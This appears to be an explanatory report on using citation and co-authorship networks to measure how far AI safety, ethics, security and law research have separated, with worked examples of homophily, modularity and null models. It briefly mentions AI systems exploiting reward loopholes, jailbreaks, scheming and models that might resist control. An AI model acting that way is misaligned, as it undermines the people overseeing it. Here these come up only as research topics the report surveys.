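# How far the AI safety, ethics, security and law literatures have diverged, measured by citation and co-authorship networks

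## What are the four literatures, and what would count as a split?

Several academic communities, each with its own vocabulary and standards of evidence, study the harms of artificial intelligence (AI) and ways to prevent them. Four have a recognisable literature: AI safety, AI ethics, AI security and AI law. Commentators often describe these communities as divided, especially safety and ethics, whose prominent members have argued in public over whether possible future catastrophes or present injustices deserve more attention.

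Bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, offers a way to check such descriptions. A researcher can use the author and reference lists of a few thousand papers to build one network of who has written with whom and another of which papers cite which, and then count the links between communities. The result depends heavily on how the researcher defines each community and on what kinds of separation the links can reveal.

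### Four literatures

AI safety research aims to prevent unintended, uncontrolled or catastrophic behaviour by AI systems. A typical question is how people can supervise a system whose work they can no longer check. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei and colleagues posted in 2016, set much of the early technical agenda with five problems: a system may do damage on the way to its goal, exploit a loophole that earns reward without doing the task, cause harm while trying things out, or fail when conditions differ from those of its training, and human supervisors cannot review everything it does. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) note in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that no peer-reviewed conference is devoted to safety alone. Safety researchers publish at general machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML, or skip peer review and post preprints and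 essays, some of them on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

AI ethics research concerns harms to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions for which nobody is accountable. Researchers often study whether a system already in use works worse for some people than for others. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The paper appeared at what is now the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), one of the field's two main venues. The other is the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Oduro used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences. About two thirds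 of the ethics papers and 97% of the safety papers came from general machine learning and language-processing conferences. The two communities have different home venues but still meet, at least physically, at the same large events.

AI security research studies how to protect AI systems from deliberate attackers, who may plant bad examples in the training data, alter an input so that the system gets it wrong, or word a request so that a chatbot drops its restrictions (a "jailbreak"). A typical question is what an outsider can extract from a model just by querying it. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of word-for-word passages of training data by querying the language model GPT-2. They published the work at the USENIX Security Symposium, a leading computer security conference. The field also has a smaller, more specialised conference, Secure and Trustworthy Machine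 Learning (SaTML).

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates the difference between a safety problem and a security problem with a message that noise may corrupt on its way. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, so that the receiver will notice the damage. The checksum is useless against somebody who changes the message on purpose, because that person can compute a new one. The sender needs a secret key instead. Safety and security researchers also assess risk differently, as *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) explains. A safety researcher, who reasons about probabilities, may tolerate a fault that would occur by accident once in a million uses, but a security researcher has to assume that an attacker will find the fault and trigger it every time.

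AI law is legal scholarship on how states regulate AI or should regulate it. A typical question is whether a law written for human decision-makers covers decisions made by software. Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, for example, argued in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (*California Law Review*, 2016) that American employment discrimination law would miss much of the bias that employers introduce through data mining. This work appears in law reviews and in specialist journals such as *Computer Law & Security Review*. (The older field called "AI and law", in which researchers build computer models of legal reasoning, is separate.) Studies that draw their papers from computer science conferences include little of this literature. Silva and Oduro found 183 papers on governance and law in their ten conferences and classified them as ethics.

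### What "AI safety" covers

The boundary of safety is the most disputed. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, start with the simplest definition, the "Safety Conception", under which a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. This definition puts a study of biased hiring software in the same field as a study of machines that might escape human control. They expect that many safety researchers would accept the definition if asked, but argue that these researchers do not use the word "safety" that way.

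Part of their evidence is how the field's organisations and leading figures describe it. The Alignment Forum says it exists mainly because of the danger that powerful, misaligned AI poses to civilisation. In an influential 2021 paper, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues defined safety research as work that makes machine learning more beneficial, and then emphasised long-term and extreme risks. Other researchers narrow the field differently, by treating it as a branch of safety engineering, which identifies hazards in engineered systems and estimates how likely they are. That definition includes reliability tests but excludes philosophical arguments about why a capable agent might seek power, which safety researchers have always considered part of their field.

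Harding and Kirk-Giannini favor the broad definition for two reasons. It explains what otherwise disparate safety projects have in common, and they think it would lead to less harm, because the safety label affects which experts policymakers listen to and which research gets priority. Their definition still excludes some ethical questions, such as who may legitimately hold power or whether a person deserves an explanation for its own sake, because these are not about reducing harm.

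The published papers on AI safety give a rather different picture of the field from its self-descriptions. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review of mostly peer-reviewed work, found safety researchers addressing a wide range of risks across the whole life of an AI system, which counts against the idea that the field is mainly about human extinction. Silva and Oduro chose a narrower definition of safety, centred on highly capable systems and on misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Even among the 2,182 papers that met it, only 28 were mainly about controlling a model that might resist, scheming, tests for dangerous capabilities or biological risk, while 72% were about interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings), simulated attacks on models or alignment training. Concern about catastrophe may well have motivated many of those papers, and a classifier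 that reads only titles and abstracts would not always detect it.

The definition of safety also partly determines whether a split appears. If safety is all work on preventing harm, it includes most of ethics, and the question becomes whether two parts of one field engage with each other. If safety means catastrophic risk, the definition itself creates some of the separation. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that their rules assign most studies of social bias in language models to ethics, so finding research on race there proves little. They base their argument on other measures, such as the vocabulary of the abstracts.

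The boundary between safety and security is also unclear. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 counts malicious use among the safety risks, but Lin and colleagues prefer to reserve "safety" for unintended harm. Qi and colleagues cite one paper that treats many security problems as part of safety, and a definition from the security field that treats safety as part of security.

### What a citation records, and what a co-authorship records

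Researchers may cite a paper because they built on it, but also to supply background or to attack it. Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2022), in *How status of research papers affects the way they are read and cited*, asked 9,380 researchers in 15 fields about a random sample of their own citations, 17,154 in all. By the researchers' own account, 54% of the cited works had influenced them little or not at all. Citations to the most famous papers were two to three times as likely to reflect substantial influence. The figure for AI research alone could differ, but this result is a reason not to treat a handful of citations between two fields as proof that they exchange ideas.

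Co-authorship data record only which names appear together on a paper, so they miss a good deal of collaboration. Laudel, in *What do we measure by co-authorships?*, interviewed scientists and found that about half of their collaborations left no trace in formal publications, and that about a third appeared only in the acknowledgements. Co-authorship can also overstate collaboration. Ponomariov and Boardman (2016), in *What is co-authorship?*, point out that a person may be listed as an author for many reasons other than having collaborated, and that evaluators use the measure "despite knowing better" because the data are so easy to get.

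If ethics authors regularly cited safety papers and got no citations back, a citation network would show the imbalance. A co-authorship network could not, because co-authorship has no direction. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) count the direction of citations as a complication and prefer co-authorship, which they regard as the more direct sign of people working together. They acknowledge that their method does not capture influence between people who read each other and never collaborate. Their choice is sensible for a question about people, but that influence is the main thing to measure for a question about literatures.

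Neither network records what researchers read but do not cite, what they argue about at workshops, or what they post on forums. This gap is probably larger for safety researchers than for legal scholars, because safety researchers publish so much outside journals and conferences.

### Three claims that often run together

A split between two communities may mean that their members do not cite each other, do not write papers together, or do not study the same problems. These meanings are easy to confuse because the three patterns tend to occur together. Each new paper adds links to both the citation and co-authorship networks, and *Evolution of interdependent co-authorship and citation networks* (2019) cites large-scale studies in which the two are strongly interdependent.

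Citation, co-authorship and work on the same problem don't always go together. Rival schools may cite each other constantly, if only to disagree, and never share an author. Two groups may also work on the same problem without reading each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list the opacity of AI systems among the concerns that ethics and safety share. Ethics researchers want explanations that a person turned down by an automated system can use, while safety researchers study the inner workings of models to understand and monitor them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that fields which coexist without engaging can end up reinventing each other's tools.

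Shared vocabulary is a poor guide to how closely researchers' work is related. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three things that researchers mean by an "aligned" system: it reliably does what its developers and users want, it does not worsen undesirable social trends, or it does not pursue goals of its own against human interests. These aims can conflict. Work that stops a model from making things up serves the first aim but may alarm someone who holds the third, because it makes a possibly deceptive system more competent. A program that compares vocabularies could still classify these two researchers' work as similar.

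Researchers have tested two of the three claims fairly directly for safety and ethics. Roytburg and Miller measured co-authorship across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that more than four in five links joined authors from the same side. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the risks and remedies in 3,555 papers and found real overlap, but also concerns specific to one field. Citation is the least examined. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model judge whether each paper refers to the other field at all, which is close to a citation count but does not show who cites whom. No study appears to count citations among all four literatures, so the evidence about security and law is indirect.

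### Diverging, or growing up apart

Two literatures have diverged only if they were once closer than they are now, so literatures that began separately and never became connected have not diverged.

Writers do not always distinguish literatures that diverged from literatures that began separately. Roytburg and Miller write that alignment research "has diverged along two largely parallel tracks". But they trace safety to philosophers of existential risk such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and ethics to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology, which would give the two separate origins. The papers they analysed date from 2020 onwards, so their data could not show an earlier common stage if there was one. Their finding that the two groups seldom collaborate stands either way. Qi and colleagues are more careful about safety and security. They describe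 the two as having evolved separately, and mention a precedent in nuclear power, where negotiators long handled protection against accidents and protection against sabotage in separate treaties.

If the literatures diverged, links between them would be common in the early years and then become rarer, whereas if they had separate origins, links would be rare from the start and might even be increasing today. A falling share of cross-field citations is not enough to show divergence, because when a literature grows quickly, its researchers have more papers in their own field to cite, and the share going to other fields can drop even if nobody's habits have changed. Any test has to allow for the size of each literature in each year.

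## How can citations show that two literatures have separated?

Researchers can account for the size of each literature by comparing the number of citations between literatures with the number expected if authors ignored field, and repeating the comparison for each period. The arithmetic is easy, but they must first make harder choices about which papers to include, how to assign each one to a field, and what kind of link to count.

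### Collecting and labelling the papers

A study's corpus is the set of papers it counts and the rule for choosing them. Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from conference proceedings, kept those containing at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, and then had a language model judge whether each remaining paper belonged. They labeled a paper "pure safety" if all its matched keywords came from the safety list, "pure ethics" if none did, and "mixed" otherwise. Anyone can repeat this procedure, but a single stray ethics term makes a safety paper "mixed", and the corpus misses papers that use none of the keywords.

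Starting from citations avoids some of this dependence on words. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, used a map of science in which an algorithm had grouped papers that cite one another. They listed 42 groups in which at least 5% of papers contained safety keywords and at least half were about AI, then cut the list to 13 by reading titles. They read random samples of abstracts from those 13 and kept the eight groups in which at least 40% of the sampled papers seemed relevant. This method finds papers that keyword searches miss, but it also brings in some irrelevant ones and still depends on what the researcher counts as safety. Toner and Acharya included work on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker designs to make a model fail. That choice puts much of AI security inside safety, so citation counts could not show a gap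 between the two.

To check the labels, two people usually sort the same sample of papers independently. Raw agreement flatters them, because they would agree on many papers by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of papers on which they agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If two labellers agree on 90% of papers and chance alone would produce 50%, kappa is 0.80.

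People who check a machine's labels can agree closely with each other that many of the labels are wrong. Muntakim, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Research Evolve?*, asked three annotators to check 300 links between papers that software had sorted by type. The annotators' agreement was 0.74 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two labellers. Agreement was higher, at 0.79, on links that the software had marked as disputes, but the annotators accepted only 63% of those labels.

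### Three ways to link two papers

The simplest of the three kinds of link is a direct citation, in which one paper cites the other. It is the only kind that has a direction.

Bibliographic coupling links two papers that cite the same third paper. In *Bibliographic coupling between scientific papers* (1963), Kessler defined one shared reference as one unit of coupling and found that papers grouped this way were closely related in content. Coupling shows whether two literatures draw on common sources, which is a weaker relationship than their authors reading each other's work. A safety paper and an ethics paper about the same chatbot may both cite the report that introduced it, even if neither author has heard of the other.

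Co-citation links two papers when a later paper cites both, and the link grows stronger with each later paper that does so. *Co-citation in the scientific literature* (Small, 1973) introduced the measure with an example from particle physics. It found that co-citation patterns differed significantly from those of bibliographic coupling but generally agreed with those of direct citation. Co-citation depends on how other people see the two papers, so a policy report that cites both *Gender Shades* and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* links them whatever their authors think of each other.

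The three measures also work at different speeds. Coupling exists on the day a paper appears and never changes, because the paper's reference list is fixed. Direct citations to a new paper accumulate over months and years, and co-citations are slower still because they need a third paper. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) covers 106,622 conference papers from 2000 to 2024. Those that reached 25 citations took about 1,150 days on average in the earliest period and about 700 in the latest. A co-citation map therefore describes the literature of a couple of years ago, even in a fast field.

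Direct citation is the best main measure of separation because it records which work from one field authors in the other acknowledge. Bibliographic coupling links papers that share references, so it is a useful check on the newest papers, which others have had little time to cite.

### Letting an algorithm find the groups

A researcher who doesn't trust keyword labels can instead run a clustering algorithm on the whole citation network. The algorithm groups papers that cite one another more than they cite the rest. If safety and ethics are separate literatures, their papers should mostly fall into different clusters.

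The algorithm needs a score to tell a good grouping from a bad one. The most common score is modularity, which Newman and Girvan, in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, proposed as a way to measure how strongly a network divides into groups and to choose how many groups there should be. Write eᵢⱼ for the fraction of all citations that run from group i to group j, aᵢ for the fraction that group i makes, and bᵢ for the fraction that it receives. Modularity is then

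Q = Σᵢ (eᵢᵢ − aᵢbᵢ)

The first term is the share of citations that stay inside a group. The second is the share that would stay inside if citing and cited papers were paired at random, with each group still making and receiving the same number of citations.

Checking every possible grouping of a large network is not feasible, so programs search for a good one step by step. The Louvain algorithm, for many years the popular choice, starts with each paper in its own group. It moves papers one at a time to whichever neighbouring group raises modularity most, then treats each group as a single node and repeats until modularity stops rising. Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, found a serious defect, which is that the algorithm can produce groups whose parts are not connected to each other. For example, a survey may be the only link between a set of fairness papers and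 a set of interpretability papers. If the algorithm later moves the survey to another group, the two sets may stay in one group with no citations connecting them. In their experiments, up to 16% of the groups were disconnected and up to 25% were badly connected.

Their replacement, the Leiden algorithm, adds a step in which it breaks up each group and rejoins only the well-connected parts before merging the group into a single node. Traag and colleagues prove that every resulting group is connected. This matters for research on divides because an algorithm that puts two unconnected literatures in one group hides the divide between them.

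When Leiden maximises modularity, it can merge a small literature, such as AI law, into a larger neighbour, a problem known as the "resolution limit". Researchers can adjust for this with a resolution parameter γ, which multiplies the term aᵢbᵢ; higher values yield more and smaller groups. The number of literatures the algorithm finds therefore depends partly on γ, and a split that appears at only one value is weak evidence. The algorithm will also divide any network into groups, even one with random links.

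An algorithm that maximises modularity chooses groups that rarely cite each other. If a researcher defines safety and ethics as two such clusters, the finding that few citations run between them follows from the definition. Labels based on the papers' text don't have this problem. A sound test is to measure how closely the clusters match labels that somebody assigned independently.

### A worked example

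An invented corpus shows how the measures behave. Safety papers make up 60% of the papers that an author could cite, and ethics papers the other 40%. Authors make 1,500 references to papers in this pool:

| | To safety | To ethics | Total made |
|---|---|---|---|
| From safety papers | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| From ethics papers | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Total received | 1,000 | 500 | 1,500 |

Five measures summarise the table. Here I is the number of references within a field, E is the number between fields, Cᵢⱼ is the number from field i to field j, Oᵢ is the total number that field i makes, and pⱼ is field j's share of the citable papers.

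| Measure | Formula | Value | Value if authors ignored field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homophily | I / (I + E) | 86.7% | 53.3% |
| E-I index | (E − I) / (E + I) | −0.73 | −0.07 |
| Cross-citation ratio, safety to ethics | Cᵢⱼ / (Oᵢ × pⱼ) | 0.25 | 1 |
| Cross-citation ratio, ethics to safety | Cᵢⱼ / (Oᵢ × pⱼ) | 0.33 | 1 |
| Modularity | Σᵢ (eᵢᵢ − aᵢbᵢ) | 0.31 | 0 |
| Assortativity | Σᵢ (eᵢᵢ − aᵢbᵢ) / (1 − Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ) | 0.70 | 0 |

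Homophily is the share of links that join members of the same group. In the example, it is (900 + 400) / 1,500, or 86.7%. That figure alone shows little about whether authors prefer to cite their own field. If they ignored field, 60% of the safety authors' 1,000 references would still go to safety papers, and 40% of the ethics authors' 500 would still go to ethics papers. Homophily would then be 800 / 1,500, or 53.3%.

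The E-I index ("external minus internal") runs from −1, when every link stays inside a group, to 1, when every link crosses between groups. Krackhardt and Stern proposed it in 1988, and according to the online guide *Krackhardt’s EI-index*, researchers can calculate it for a whole network, a single group or one person. For a whole network, it is homophily on a different scale (1 − 2 × 0.867 = −0.73). Like homophily, it depends on the relative sizes of the fields, so zero is usually not the neutral point. If one field produced 90% of the papers and 90% of the references, authors who ignored field when citing would score −0.64.

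The cross-citation ratio corrects for field size by dividing the number of references one field makes to another by the number expected if authors ignored field. Safety authors make 100 references to ethics where 400 are expected, a ratio of 0.25. Ethics authors make 100 to safety where 300 are expected, a ratio of 0.33. Safety authors seem to neglect ethics somewhat more than the reverse, but only when the expected counts are based on each field's share of papers. Ethics has 40% of the papers and receives only 33% of the citations. If the expected counts are based on shares of citations received, as in modularity, they are 333 in each direction and both ratios are 0.30.

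Both baselines are reasonable. A baseline using shares of papers shows how authors treat what is available to read. One using shares of citations takes as given how often each field is cited, which is a drawback if ethics papers attract few citations precisely because safety authors ignore them. Some studies use other baselines. Li and colleagues, for example, describe a baseline that preserves the number of citations each subfield makes and receives, but their formula multiplies the two subfields' shares of papers by the total number of citations. Under that formula, a subfield whose authors write long reference lists will seem to cite every subfield more than expected. Ratios from two studies are comparable only if both used the same formula.

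Modularity is 0.31 in the example, but this is hard to interpret alone because the maximum depends on the sizes of the groups. With these totals, the maximum is 0.44. Newman's *Mixing patterns in networks* defines assortativity as modularity divided by its maximum, so 0 means that citations ignore field and 1 means that none cross between fields. The example's assortativity is 0.70, which is 70% of the way from random mixing to complete separation. The formula has the same form as Cohen's kappa, with "both ends of the link are in the same field" in place of "agreement".

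Newman also estimates the error in this number by removing one link at a time and recalculating, which gives about 0.02 in the example. That is probably too small for real citation data, because the method treats each link as an independent observation, and the references in one paper all reflect one team's reading.

Labelling errors matter more. If a program puts 10% of papers in the wrong field at random, homophily falls from 86.7% to about 73%, although the citations are the same. Random errors therefore tend to make two literatures look closer than they are. Errors that depend on the citations, such as those of a program that uses a paper's references to decide its field, tend to make them look further apart.

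A single figure for a whole network can also hide large differences within it. *Multiscale mixing patterns in networks* (2017) shows five networks, each with 40 nodes, 160 links and an assortativity of zero, whose local patterns of linking differ widely. An assortativity of 0.70 could come from two literatures whose subfields are all separated to a similar degree, or from two in which a few subfields, perhaps interpretability, cite the other literature freely while the rest never do.

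### Comparing with a random network

The right-hand column of the second table shows the simplest null model, a randomised version of the network that shows what a measure would be if field did not matter. Papers vary widely in how many citations they attract, and one famous paper can distort a simple baseline, so researchers also use two other baselines that work on the real network.

To shuffle labels, a researcher keeps every link in place, randomly reassigns the "safety" and "ethics" labels among the papers, and recalculates homophily. In the example, this would give about 52%, assuming that 60% of the citing papers are also safety papers. To rewire, the researcher swaps links at random while keeping each paper's label and number of links. Roytburg and Miller ran both tests a thousand times each on their co-authorship networks and counted how often a random network was as divided as the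 real one. Rewiring a citation network must also prevent papers from citing later ones, such as a 2021 paper citing one from 2024.

Researchers often report the outcome as a z-score, the observed value minus the average of the random networks, divided by their standard deviation. A z-score measures how sure one can be that a preference exists, not how strong the preference is. Compared with random networks in which authors ignore field, the example has a z-score of about 26. Multiplying every number in the table by ten would raise the z-score to about 83 but leave homophily and the ratios unchanged.

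Network growth can distort comparisons of z-scores over time. In *Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience*, Fontaine, Gargiulo and colleagues (2023) measured co-authorship between neuroscientists who use AI and those who do not, and compared it with 100 rewired networks for each year from 1970 to 2019. The z-score was negative throughout, fell until about 2015 and then recovered somewhat. They conclude that the two groups grew apart. They may be right, but the network was also growing, and a constant preference for co-authors in one's own group would then produce the same kind of fall.

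A citation rate below chance is also weak evidence that two fields have separated, because scientists specialise and almost any two specialties cite each other less than chance would predict. Muntakim and colleagues calculated ratios among natural language processing, machine learning and computer vision for 2022–2024, using real reference lists. Vision papers cited language papers at 0.11 of the expected rate, and machine learning papers cited language papers at 0.38. The invented ratios of 0.25 and 0.33 would be unremarkable by comparison. Showing that safety and ethics are unusually divided requires comparing them with other neighbouring fields that nobody describes as divided.

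The same study shows that substitutes for citations can mislead. Muntakim and colleagues first computed the ratios from links that software had inferred from the papers' claims and abstracts. Those links gave a ratio of 0.07 for vision papers citing language papers and 0.86 for vision papers citing machine learning papers. With real references, the second ratio rose to 1.12, so vision and machine learning went from seeming slightly separated to slightly overconnected.

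### Repeating the measurement by year

To test for divergence, a researcher has to calculate the measures separately for each year or period. *Collaboration in sensor network research* (2009) calculated assortativity in a co-authorship network for every year from 2001 to 2007, by the authors' institution, department, position and country of origin.

The main danger in comparing raw citation shares over time is that a field's growth can be mistaken for greater engagement with it. Suppose that safety rises from 25% to 50% of the citable papers over some years, and that the share of ethics papers' references that go to safety rises from 10% to 15%. The cross-citation ratio then falls from 0.10 / 0.25 = 0.40 to 0.15 / 0.50 = 0.30. Ethics papers cite safety more than they used to, but much less than its growth would lead one to expect.

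The ratio's maximum falls as a field grows, from 4 when the field makes up a quarter of the pool to 2 when it makes up half. An odds ratio has no such limit. Ethics authors' odds of citing safety rather than ethics were 10 to 90 at the start, against 25 to 75 in the pool, for an odds ratio of 0.33. At the end they were 15 to 85, against 50 to 50 in the pool, for an odds ratio of 0.18. The decline is steeper by this measure, so the falling maximum didn't cause it.

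However, changing which papers count as citable can reverse this result. Authors mostly cite papers that have been out for a while. If safety makes up 50% of all published papers but only 35% of those old enough to have been noticed, the final ratio is 0.15 / 0.35 = 0.43, slightly higher than the 0.40 at the start (assuming the starting figure needs no such correction), so the same references now suggest that the fields are moving together. Because the AI safety literature is growing so quickly, this choice could decide the result. A careful study would count as citable only papers that appeared before each citing paper, and would test several delays between publication and citation.

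Frank, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research*, traced citations between AI and other fields back to 1950. They found that the social and behavioural sciences were not keeping up with the volume of AI research, a conclusion that depends on comparing citations with the amount of research available to cite. Their data also show that early AI papers drew heavily on philosophy, geography and art, while modern ones refer most to mathematics and computer science.

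Clusters make yearly comparisons harder because new papers cite old ones in new combinations, so the groups shift each time somebody reruns the algorithm. Between Toner and Acharya's analysis and its publication, a major update to the map replaced all eight of their clusters, and they had to list the nearest equivalents. Labels that stay with a paper are easier to use in a study of change over time.

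### What a citation can mean

Every measure so far counts all citations alike, so citing a paper to criticize or merely acknowledge it raises the cross-citation ratio as much as citing it to build on its work.

It is hard to establish how common hostile citations are. Muntakim and colleagues classified 573,126 links between technical papers by purpose and marked 1.5% as disputes. That is probably an overestimate, since their software searched for phrases such as "in contrast to" and "unlike", which authors generally use to describe a difference in method. But a search for set phrases will also miss politely worded criticism. The rate could be considerably higher between the two sides of the safety–ethics argument, whose authors share fewer assumptions than authors within machine learning do.

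The survey by Teplitskiy and colleagues suggests that routine acknowledgement is likely to be the bigger problem. Routine citations may also go to the same few well-known papers. If 80 of the 100 references from safety to ethics in the worked example went to *Gender Shades*, those 80 would show only that safety authors knew one famous result. To check for this, a researcher can count how many different papers receive the cross-field citations and recalculate the ratio without the ten most cited. The researcher can also record where each citation appears in the text, since a paper discussed in the methods section probably mattered more than one in a list of six in the first paragraph.

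Citations made to criticize a paper or out of courtesy can make two literatures look closer than they are, but seldom further apart. A low ratio is therefore stronger evidence that they have separated than a high ratio is that they are exchanging ideas.

### Citations or co-authorship?

Roytburg and Miller prefer co-authorship to citation data, which they regard as noisy and as an imperfect sign of how people receive an idea. They add that AI researchers collaborate enough to form a dense co-authorship network, with more than three authors per paper in their corpus. Both points are fair, and co-authorship is also visible the day a paper comes out. Author lists are nearly always complete, whereas Muntakim and colleagues could obtain reference lists for only 21,633 of their 32,559 papers.

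Co-authorship data can exaggerate a divide because researchers usually label authors by what they have written, so people who write a paper together share part of their label. Roytburg and Miller score authors by combining the scores of their papers. A "pure safety" author and a "pure ethics" author therefore cannot have written a paper together, because the joint paper would have changed the label of at least one of them. The two camps can be linked only through authors labelled mixed. The scoring rule thus creates some of the homophily in the network, and neither shuffling labels nor rewiring links removes it, because neither test recalculates the labels. Fontaine and colleagues' groups have a milder form of the problem, since by definition nobody in their non-AI group can have co-written an AI paper, and the two groups can collaborate only on other papers. Researchers can avoid the problem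 by labelling each author from papers that the two collaborators did not write together, or from work before the year in question.

A citation network avoids this problem as long as the labels come from each paper's own text. It also keeps many more people. To get a usable co-authorship network, Roytburg and Miller had to leave out everyone with only one paper in the corpus, which reduced 20,690 authors to 4,564. This excludes newcomers, who might be the ones to cross between fields. Co-authorship also fits some disciplines badly. Legal scholars often write alone, so a co-authorship network would show AI law as isolated individuals, even if they read widely.

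The two kinds of data can disagree. Fontaine and colleagues ranked the disciplines cited by AI papers and by other papers in neuroscience journals, and found that the two rankings grew steadily more alike over the same fifty years in which the authors seemed to separate. However, the references most distinctive of the AI papers shifted towards computer science and engineering, which complicates this result. A study that can collect both kinds of data should therefore report them separately.

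### From two literatures to four

The table for safety, ethics, security and law would have four rows for the citing literatures and four columns for the cited ones. Four of its sixteen cells count references within a literature. The other twelve count references between literatures, with one cell for each direction of the six possible pairs, and each cell has its own cross-citation ratio. Homophily, modularity and assortativity use the same formulas, with sums over four groups.

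The share of references expected to stay within a field by chance depends on how many fields are compared. With two equally large fields, authors who ignored field would make 50% of their references to their own, and with four they would make 25%. A homophily of 60% therefore shows little preference for one's own field when there are two fields and a strong preference when there are four, so a figure for safety and ethics alone cannot be compared directly with a figure for all four literatures.

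Small groups are particularly easy to misread. Newman illustrates assortativity with a table of heterosexual couples in San Francisco in 1992, sorted into four ethnic groups. The table's assortativity is 0.62. Men in the smallest group, "other", found only about 30% of their partners within it, a much lower share than in the other three groups, so they seem more open to partners from outside. But so few women were in that group that 30% is more than three times what chance would produce. Similarly, AI law papers might mostly cite other fields because there is little AI law to cite, yet still cite AI law far more often than chance would predict.

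The twelve ratios need to be reported separately, because a single coefficient for the whole table could hide large differences between them. Safety and security might cite each other at 0.9 of the expected rate while both cite law at 0.05, and a number in between would describe neither relationship. Ratios that involve a small literature will also be unstable. If law makes up 3% of the pool and security papers make 500 references to the pool, the expected number to law is 15, and five more citations would raise the ratio from 0.33 to 0.67.

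Most references in AI papers are to work outside the four literatures. A paper on jailbreaks, for example, will cite the model it attacks, a few datasets and some general work on machine learning. A researcher can add a fifth column for everything else, or count only references among the four, as Muntakim and colleagues did for their three fields. Counting only internal references keeps the ratios simple but leaves few data, with a median of four references per paper in their study. It can also hide that a literature barely cites the other three, or itself. Legal scholarship adds another difficulty because many of its references are to statutes and court decisions, which are not papers.

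## How large is each literature, and how fast has it grown?

A cross-citation ratio depends on an estimate of each literature's size, and published estimates vary widely. Counts of AI safety papers for roughly the same years range from about 2,000 to more than 50,000. These counts are based on different definitions of safety and different sources, and none covers all four literatures using the same method.

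### The broadest count of safety research

The largest figures come from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that about 45,000 safety-related articles were published from 2018 to 2023. Output grew 312% over that period, with an especially large jump in 2023. Safety still made up only about 2% of AI research, because the rest of the field was growing too.

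ETO defines safety research as work to ensure that AI systems perform their intended functions "with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world use. The definition covers alignment, control, explainability, bias, and robustness to inputs that an attacker has designed. It leaves out theoretical arguments about what fairness means, most work on privacy-preserving machine learning, and much public policy research. ETO's 45,000 articles therefore combine technical safety with large parts of ethics and security, and probably include very little law.

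To find these articles, the Center's staff first labelled a set by hand. ETO then wrote simple rules that used keywords or clues such as the year of publication to guess whether an article was about safety, and kept only rules for which at least 74% of the articles picked out were about safety. ETO used these rules to roughly label a training set, trained a classifier on it, and ran the classifier on every English-language AI article in its database. The 74% minimum applies to the individual rules, not the finished classifier, and ETO describes its totals as estimates.

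ETO last updated its online dashboard, the *Research Almanac*, in August 2026, and the figures now cover 2019–2024. The dashboard lists 11,829 safety articles with an American author, 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles worldwide. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* gives nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine as roughly 10% of AI research, which implies about two million AI articles. Safety's share would then be a little under 3%, probably not much higher than in 2017–2022. For that earlier period, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counted about 30,000 safety articles, and ETO's *The state of global AI research* counted about 1.2 million AI articles. That is a share of 2.5%, although ETO reported it as 2%.

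The totals of 45,000 and 56,000 can't be compared to measure growth either, because ETO revised its underlying database between the two editions, including its records of where authors work. ETO attributed 30% of the safety articles from 2018–2023 to American authors, which would be about 13,500. The American total in the newer edition is lower, even though its window is a year later and American output rose 66% within it. Within the newer edition, output grew much faster in China (365%) and India (1,481%) than in the United States.

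### A narrow count at ten conferences

Silva and Oduro, whose definition centres on highly capable systems, found far fewer papers and much faster growth. Safety papers at the ten conferences rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of all accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), while ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213. Safety papers outnumbered ethics papers for the first time in 2025.

Shares matter more than counts because the conferences have grown so much. Five leading AI conferences published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, according to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026). The number of papers at the ten conferences in Silva and Oduro's corpus nearly tripled between 2020 and 2025, so a 38-fold increase in safety papers is about a 13-fold increase in share. Ethics papers nearly quadrupled, but their share rose only from 4.6% to 6.0%.

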